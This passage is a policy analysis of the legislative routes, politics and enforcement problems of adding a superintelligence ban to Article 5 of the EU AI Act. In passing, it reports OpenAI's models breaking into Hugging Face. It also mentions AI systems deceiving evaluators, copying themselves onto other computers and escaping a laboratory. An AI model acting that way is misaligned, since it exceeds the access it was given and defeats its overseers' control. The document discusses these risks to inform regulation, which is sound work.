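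Even a good submission might only get superintelligence added to the subjects to monitor, as happened with the malware proposal. That would still be useful, because the Commission has said it will pay particular attention to those subjects when it gathers evidence for its next assessment, and superintelligence is not yet among them.

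## The routes for amending Article 5

Only the European Parliament and the Council can change Article 5, by passing a law, and they can normally do so only after the European Commission proposes one. The Commission therefore could not add superintelligence to the Article 5 list itself, even if it decided that it belonged there. In its 2026 review, the Commission promises only that if it finds a need for change, it will report this and "consider" proposing legislation.

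### What the Commission can change without a new law

Other parts of the Act are easier to change than Article 5. The Commission can use delegated acts to add, change or remove high-risk uses and to adjust the compute threshold for models with systemic risk. Once it adopts an act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The current list of these powers, in the European Union's Digital Omnibus, does not cover Article 5.

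Undecided politicians and governments make a delegated act more likely to pass and a new prohibition more likely to fail. Opponents can block a delegated act only with a majority of all the Parliament's members (361 of 720) or a large majority of governments in the Council, whereas supporters of a new prohibition need majorities in both institutions to pass it.

The Commission could not use its delegated powers to ban superintelligence indirectly. It may add high-risk uses only in eight areas, which include education, employment and policing but not AI research. Classifying a use as high-risk also does not ban it, because such uses are lawful if companies meet the requirements.

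There are good reasons to make bans harder to change. The EU's treaties let legislators delegate only the non-essential parts of a law. The Court of Justice held in 2012 (C-355/10) that legislators must make the main political choices themselves, particularly where a rule seriously restricts fundamental rights. Deciding which AI nobody may supply is plainly such a choice. The procedure also protects existing bans. The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list if it finds that the risk has fallen enough, but it could not lift a prohibition that way, even if it wanted Europe to build superintelligence.

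The drawback is that legislation is slow. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law, and even the hurried Digital Omnibus took nearly eight months. At the AI Act's pace, a ban that the Commission proposed in January 2027 would become law in the spring of 2030, two years after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher.

A ban in Article 5 can also go out of date. If it named a compute limit, legislators would have to reopen the Act whenever more efficient training made the limit useless. In 2021, more than 100 civil society organisations asked for a way to update the list of bans as AI changed. The final Act provides for an annual review of the list, but legislators must still amend the Act to change it.

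A drafter could recover some of the speed by splitting the rules. Article 5 would contain the ban and a definition of superintelligence, and the Commission could use delegated acts to adjust technical details, such as the amount of compute that triggers mandatory testing. The Digital Omnibus created two new powers of this kind, so legislators are still willing to grant them. But they probably could not let the Commission decide what counts as superintelligence, because they have to make that political choice themselves.

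### Four ways to begin

There are four realistic ways to bring a superintelligence ban before the Parliament and the Council.

| Route | Who has to start it | Realistic time until a ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal after a review | A majority of the 27 commissioners | Two to five years |
| Request from the Parliament or the Council | 361 members of the Parliament, or 14 governments | Three to seven years |
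| Citizens' initiative | A million signatories | Four to seven years |
| Amendment to a proposal already under negotiation | Members of the Parliament, or a government | One to four years from the original proposal |

The times are rough estimates. Each includes any time the route adds before the legislation starts, eight months to three years for the legislation itself, and then about six months before the ban applies.

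Whichever route they choose, supporters need a majority of the votes cast in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If the two institutions can't agree at first reading, the Parliament needs 361 votes to amend the Council's version.

Four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models behind chatbots, partly to protect European developers. The three countries have about 47% of that population, so their governments would need only one more to block a ban. They eventually accepted the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but that chapter is much milder than a prohibition.

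### A Commission proposal and the reviews of 2028 and 2029

The Commission could propose the ban after one of its annual reviews. It would normally spend about a year consulting on the ban and assessing its likely costs. This route would have an advantage in the Council, where governments can change a proposal against the Commission's wishes only if they are unanimous.

The most likely failure is that the Commission never proposes the amendment, since it has been trying to simplify the Act and already describes its powers as sufficient.

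The Act also requires wider reviews, listed on the European Commission's help site. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate how well supervision works and whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. This evaluation would be a good time to propose a power to suspend training runs, although it does not cover the list of prohibitions.

By 2 August 2029, the Commission must report on the whole Act and, where appropriate, propose amendments. Europeans elect a new Parliament that June and the present Commission's term ends in the autumn, so the next Commission would probably have to decide what to propose. A ban that originated in the 2029 report might not apply until 2032 or later.

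### A request from the Parliament or the Council

Neither the Parliament nor the Council can introduce a bill, but each can ask the Commission for one. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do so under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, while the Council needs a simple majority of governments under Article 241. The Commission may refuse, but it must give reasons. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has promised since 2019 to answer the Parliament's requests with legislation where the EU has the power to act.

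Even if the Commission proposes a law that Parliament requested, the law may not pass, as happened with the AI Liability Directive. In October 2020, Parliament voted 626 to 25 to request rules to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. The Commission proposed a directive almost two years later, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that when members complained in October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council". Governments that could not agree on compensation for victims would hardly find it easier to agree on a ban that some of the world's richest companies oppose.

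A request from the Council would be safer in this respect, because more than half the governments would already have asked for the law. But the Council seldom makes such requests, and the Commission can be slow to act on them. In November 2019, the Council asked the Commission for a study of new gene-editing techniques and, if appropriate, a proposal, which the Commission made in July 2023.

### A citizens' initiative

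A citizens' initiative is the only route that people outside the institutions can start. Seven EU citizens living in seven different member states ask the Commission to register their request. The Commission normally has two months to check, among other things, that the request is not plainly outside its powers. A request for a superintelligence ban would probably pass this check, since the EU's internal-market power arguably covers at least a ban on sale.

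The organisers then have a year to collect a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. After national authorities have checked the signatures, the Parliament holds a hearing and the Commission responds. All this takes about two years.

The Commission can refuse a European citizens' initiative however many people sign it. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that the Commission has no duty to propose a law in response. Even if the Commission agrees to act, the initiative may not achieve much. After some 1.4 million people signed End the Cage Age, an initiative against keeping farm animals in cages, the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023 but missed that deadline.

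Most initiatives fail earlier, for lack of signatures. The closest precedent is Reclaim Your Face, which asked the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance while legislators were negotiating the AI Act. It closed in 2022 with about 80,000 signatures, less than a tenth of what it needed. Its organisers still got part of what they wanted because they had also lobbied the negotiators directly. Article 5 now bans face scraping and restricts live identification. A small group campaigning against superintelligence might also achieve more by lobbying than by spending a year collecting signatures.

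### An amendment to another proposal

The quickest route is to amend a proposal that the Parliament and the Council are already negotiating, as was done for the nudification ban. A member of the responsible parliamentary committee or a government in the Council can suggest the amendment.

Some stages take only days. The Parliament's negotiators followed the Council in adding the nudification ban, putting it into a compromise text dated 11 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. A week later the committees approved the whole package by 101 votes to 9, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*.

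Supporters of a ban would have difficulty finding a suitable proposal to amend. The Parliament's rules exclude amendments that do not directly relate to the text, so supporters would do best to wait for a proposal that reopens the AI Act. Among the Commission's other recent proposals, the Cloud and AI Development Act is fairly close in subject. But *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes a researcher who describes it as an attempt to triple the EU's computing capacity. The act's backers would not welcome an amendment banning the most ambitious use of that capacity.

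If the Commission objected to the amendment, the Council could accept it only unanimously, so a single government could stop the ban. The Commission could also withdraw its proposal if the amendment would defeat the proposal's purpose, a power the Court of Justice accepted in 2015 (C-409/13).

The nudification ban seems to have met no such resistance. But a ban on developing superintelligence would also need amendments elsewhere in the Act, which makes it a lot to attach to a bill about something else.

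### What new guidelines could do

The Commission can revise its guidelines on Article 5 whenever it thinks this necessary, without the legislators' approval. Member states must take the guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties, so a new interpretation can have practical effects even though it is not binding.

The Commission could, for example, state that a company puts a system into service as soon as its own engineers start working with it. It could also explain when a system that deceives its evaluators breaches the ban on manipulation. Either change would help regulators apply the existing bans to some dangerous systems before their public release.

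But guidelines cannot add a practice to the list, extend the list to models or remove the exclusion for research.

### Where the EU's institutions stand

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no proposal to add superintelligence to the Article 5 list and no registered citizens' initiative to ban it. The people who could start the amendment process mostly favour talks with the companies or an international agreement.

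Von der Leyen called for restraint in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. Soares and Jahangir report that she warned of growing dangers from self-improving models and wanted Europe to "pace the frontier". She said the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on such models, and that Europe should be equally clear.

According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of initiatives from the Commission President's speech, the Commission will bring the main AI laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support their own efforts to pace development. It will also continue to work with other countries on model evaluation, verification and early warning. The list includes no new prohibition on advanced AI.

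Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Since Amodei opposes a ban, a Commission that borrows his approach is unlikely to propose one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was more positive about the speech but thought Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and a plan for systems that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control.

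Von der Leyen also said that Europe does not need to develop the most advanced AI to gain the most from it. Supporters of a ban could cite this remark, because it suggests that Europe would lose less than the United States by giving up the race. But her point depends on somebody else building the technology and letting Europeans use it.

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution calls for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global implications for security and society. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that members also want safeguards that do not unnecessarily hamper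 innovation.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is an ambiguous model for people who want a ban. It bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it recognises five nuclear powers and promotes peaceful nuclear energy. A similar AI agreement might limit who may build the most powerful systems without banning them for everyone.

The resolution is not a request under Article 225, so the Commission does not have to propose legislation or give reasons for refusing. But it received 405 votes, 44 more than such a request needs, so the same majority could make one.

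The same majority probably would not want a ban. In the 22 October debate that Soares covered, several members compared AI's risks to those of nuclear weapons but drew different conclusions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that included the United States and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections and mandatory testing before AI reaches the market. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who helped steer the Digital Omnibus through the Parliament, said that Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind.

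Voss, Kokalari and von der Leyen all belong to the European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group. The centre and left groups lack the seats to pass a ban alone, so supporters would probably have to persuade a good part of the EPP. Some EPP members are open to international limits, including Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, who drafted the November resolution. In April, his committee invited national parliaments to discuss a possible international convention on AI, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

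National governments have been more cautious. Finland and Norway want an international body to monitor AI safety. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), 20 other countries have signed their initiative and the EU supports it. Monitoring falls far short of prohibition, but a treaty banning superintelligence would need similar monitoring. Uuk later summarised a report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that November's midterm elections had weakened President Trump, who has opposed one.

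### What campaigners in Europe ask for

PauseAI, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to build more powerful AI, lobbied the Parliament in February 2026. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked members to support a pause in the development of superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. He called the AI Act important but said it was not designed to deal with the existential risk from this race.

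Several members were sympathetic. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said that political momentum was building towards a moratorium. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European People's Party, feared that "something terrible might happen" if nobody regulated the pace of development. Brando Benifei, who does not favour banning research, agreed that loss of control was a real threat. These remarks come from the campaign's account of its own event, which probably shows the members at their most supportive.

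ControlAI is campaigning country by country. Its *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The statement names one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves, and still says that Canada should negotiate the regime, presumably because it was adapted from a Canadian version. ControlAI has far more support among lawmakers in Britain, but Britain, unlike Germany, has no vote in the Council on amending Article 5.

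Campaigners have a good reason to prefer a treaty, since an EU ban would not stop laboratories elsewhere. But the EU would still need a law to apply the treaty to companies. Similarly, after governments agreed in September 1987 to phase down ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, passed a regulation in October 1988 limiting the chemicals' production and consumption.

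A treaty against superintelligence could lead to an Article 5 entry in the same way. The Commission would have a clear reason to propose the ban, and opponents could no longer argue that Europe was giving up the technology alone. Governments that had just signed the treaty would also find it hard to vote against the law implementing it.

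## Enforcement, and laboratories outside the EU

A ban on superintelligence in Article 5 would come with regulators, complaint procedures and the Act's highest fines. Legislators designed these for AI that companies supply or use in the EU. The ban would also have to stop companies from finishing a system in private, and most of the companies that might try are outside Europe.

### Who enforces Article 5

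According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement of the prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the first of them took effect. Three bodies share the work:

- the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines;
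- national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that takes unsafe toys off sale, supervise most other systems;
- the European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use.

The AI Office would normally supervise a laboratory that built a superintelligent system on its own model. The laboratory could not get a more lenient national regulator by putting the model and the product in separate subsidiaries. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office is also responsible when the two providers belong to the same group. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists some exceptions, such as systems for law enforcement and border management.

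Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority can demand documents, test the system and inspect the company's premises. If it finds a breach, it gives the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system in its own country and must tell the other member states, which have 30 days to object in an Article 5 case. The Commission then has 60 days to settle any dispute. These two limits are shorter than the three months and six months allowed for other breaches, but they are still slow for a system that could copy itself onto other computers within hours.

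Many member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating the authorities that the Act requires. Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. As of 17 June 2026, according to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, nine member states had designated both required authorities, 12 were partway there, and six had designated neither. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were among the 12.

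More than nine countries can probably enforce Article 5. Spain has had an AI supervisory agency since 2023, but the country counted as incomplete because it had yet to appoint a notifying authority. Notifying authorities approve the bodies that test high-risk systems and have no role in the prohibitions. In June, other countries were close to adopting their laws. But a government can designate an authority without giving it enough staff to enforce the prohibitions.

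No authority appears to have published a decision or a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. Four months is too short a time to read much into this. The first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million for Google, came eight months after that law began to apply. The detailed rules for the AI Office's cases about AI systems were also still a draft in mid-November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

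### Whether the fines would deter anyone

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is:

€40 billion × 0.07 = €2.8 billion

The Act's rules for general-purpose models cap fines at 3% of turnover, which would allow a fine of only €1.2 billion. The authority also has to consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated, so the actual fine could be much lower.

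A company that cared only about money would go ahead if:

chance of success × profit from success > chance of a fine × size of the fine

Suppose the company regards the full fine of €2.8 billion as certain and gives its project a 10% chance of producing superintelligence. The project is worth the risk if success would bring in more than €28 billion after costs, which is 70% of a year's turnover. If the company thinks the authority has a 50% chance of catching it, the figure falls to €14 billion. Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate of its potential market is far larger than either figure.

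Losing its European customers would cost the same company more than the fine. If a quarter of its turnover came from the EU, it would lose €10 billion in revenue every year. But an order under Article 5 removes only the offending system, so a company that kept its superintelligence in the laboratory could go on selling its ordinary chatbot.

The fines have another weakness when the offender is small. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is *lower*. This protects a ten-person firm from a €35 million fine for a badly designed emotion detector. In AI, however, a company can have few employees, no sales and billions in investment. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that superintelligence would be its first product. A start-up of this kind with no turnover,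 if it met the EU's definition of a small company, would face a maximum fine of zero. Anyone adding superintelligence to Article 5 would have to remove the lower maximum for that entry.

Prison might deter executives who are willing to risk their shareholders' money, and both the UK and the US bills provide for it. The EU could do something similar only by passing a separate directive requiring member states to create a criminal offence, as it did for insider dealing in 2014.

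Even a much larger penalty would come too late if a laboratory had already lost control of a superintelligence. A ban could still deter companies, but only if they believed the authorities would discover the work before it was finished.

### How an authority would find a forbidden training run

According to Marcelin, market surveillance authorities check systems once they are on the market. An outside body also examines some high-risk systems beforehand. Article 5 has no such stage, because companies do not normally seek approval for prohibited practices.

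The authority also could not rely on complaints from victims, as it can with the existing prohibitions, because training a model does not directly affect anyone outside the laboratory.

For now the EU depends largely on what companies choose to report, and a company deliberately breaking a ban would not report it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

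An authority could instead look for the chips and electricity used in training. Figures for a single chip give a rough idea of how visible a three-month training run would be. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

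| Training run | Operations | H100 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large run | 5 × 10^26 | About 160,000 | About 225 megawatts |
| A run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | About 3,200 | About 4.5 megawatts |
| The efficient future system used earlier to compare definitions | 9 × 10^23 | About 290 | About 0.4 megawatts |

Nobody can hide a very large training run from the electricity grid, but a run at the EU threshold would fit into an ordinary commercial data centre, and the efficient system would need only a small part of one. EU law requires data centres whose computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use once a year. A site with 290 such chips would fall below that limit, and newer chips would need even less room.

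Electricity readings also do not show whether a building's chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an authority would need records of who had bought or rented large numbers of chips, and inspectors who could check the computers' logs against what the company had declared. The AI Act does not require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people this autumn, according to a *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, and inspecting data centres would be a new job for them.

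Employees are probably the best source of information. Dozens of people would normally know about a large training run, and some might be frightened by it. The AI Office already has a secure tool through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. The drafter of a ban would need to ensure that the tool covered a laboratory that had never supplied an AI system or model, because such a laboratory is not yet a provider under the Act.

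The detection problem strengthens the case for requiring approval before large training runs, as the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would. An inspector who finds an unregistered cluster of chips could then act without first proving that the model on it is on its way to superintelligence. This would not help with the smallest runs, but it would at least cover the methods that the leading companies use today.

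### What the Act reaches outside the EU

Article 2(1) of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, covers providers that supply AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those providers are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output used in the EU. According to Recital 22, the rule on output is meant to stop European companies from sending work abroad to a system they could not lawfully use at home.

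Suppose Article 5 prohibited supplying and using superintelligent systems, and the EU had also amended the Act to prohibit developing them on its territory. A laboratory in Texas would be in the following position.

| What the laboratory does | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains the system in Texas and keeps it there | No |
| Rents a data centre in Finland for the training | Yes, because the development takes place in the EU |
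| Sells access to customers in the EU | Yes |
| Runs the system in Texas and sends its research to a client in Paris | Probably, if it intended the results for use in the EU |
| Blocks European users, but a company in Milan gets round the block | Probably not, but the company in Milan would be in breach |

The first row matters most, because an escaped system would spread beyond Texas. No rewording of Article 2(1) would solve this, even one that extended the ban to training anywhere in the world, because the EU has no inspectors in Texas and no power to enter the laboratory.

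Even a fine can be hard to collect. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs taken from the internet, a practice that entry (e) now bans. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable and did not pay. The large AI companies could not ignore a fine so easily, because they have European offices, bank accounts and customers, but a specialised laboratory with none of these could do as Clearview did.

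### Europe's share of the race

The EU has few frontier laboratories to regulate at home. Mistral, in Paris, is the best known, while Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. In a 2025 note, economists at the US Federal Reserve put the EU's share of high-end AI computing capacity at about 5%, compared with 74% for the United States and 14% for China. Those shares will have changed since, but *Can Europe catch up with AI?* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026) still described Europe in January as lagging behind both countries.

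These figures underlie the most common objection to a European ban, that it would bind only people who are not competing to build superintelligence. When Ursula von der Leyen called for a slowdown in September, members of the European Parliament had a mixed reaction. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), the sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. In October's debate, Soares reports, Arba Kokalari went further and argued that Europe can shape the world's AI rules only if it is also a leading developer.

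Kokalari's claim is too strong as a general rule. The EU has shaped the conduct of foreign technology companies for years without leading in their technology, because those companies want its 450 million customers. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, worried about the opposite danger, that Europe would lose its credibility in setting standards by turning towards deregulation.

### What companies have done in response to EU rules

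AI companies do change their products for Europe. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored it within about four weeks by adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. In 2024, X agreed not to train Grok on posts it had collected from European users that summer, after the Irish data protection authority took the company to court. By August 2026, when the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the code on marking AI-generated content. Gao reports that OpenAI had extended its marking methods to audio.

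Companies have also delayed products in the EU or withheld them. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold from the EU its upcoming models that handle images as well as text. It cited an unpredictable regulatory environment, and released the models elsewhere.

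These companies altered a product, left Europeans' data out of it, or sold it to everyone else first, but none stopped developing a capability. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence over the rest of the world the "Brussels effect", and it is strongest when a company finds it cheaper to make one version for all its markets, as with a watermark. With superintelligence, the cheapest response to a European sales ban would be to leave Europe out, as Meta did, and continue development.

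### Making market access depend on conduct abroad

The EU could use its market more aggressively by barring a company from selling *any* general-purpose AI in Europe if that company was developing superintelligence anywhere in the world. The company with €40 billion in turnover would then have €10 billion a year at stake, even if it never offered the forbidden system in Europe.

This threat would be stronger than a fine but harder to believe. European businesses, hospitals and governments rely on the American models that the EU would be threatening to remove, and will rely on them more as the models improve. The United States would probably object too. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and Europe buys most of its AI chips from American firms. According to the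 *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, the Commission had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of what the EU might lose if other countries did not follow.

Every frontier laboratory needs advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Restricting exports of these machines could slow AI development everywhere, but only after some years, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. The power to restrict exports comes from export control law, and an entry in Article 5 would not provide it.

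Most of the members who spoke in October wanted to use Europe's influence to get an agreement. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, proposed a global forum with the United States, China and other technological powers, and Michael McNamara said that the EU had to talk to people it disagreed with, including China. A European ban could help or hinder those talks. It would show that a large economy was willing to bind itself, and would give other governments a text to copy, but it would also concede something that negotiators might have wanted to trade.

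A dispute over aviation suggests how this might go. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of entire flights to and from its airports, including the parts outside European airspace. The Court of Justice had upheld the scheme (C-366/10), reasoning that it applied only to airlines that chose to use those airports. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress authorised the government to bar American airlines from taking part. Later that year, the Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents. In 2016 the United Nations' aviation agency adopted a global scheme, which many environmental groups considered much too weak.

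Supporters of a European superintelligence ban could reasonably count this as a success, because EU pressure helped bring about an agreement that had been stuck for years. But a weak climate agreement still prevents some emissions, whereas a superintelligence treaty that left out one capable country might only change which laboratory built superintelligence first.
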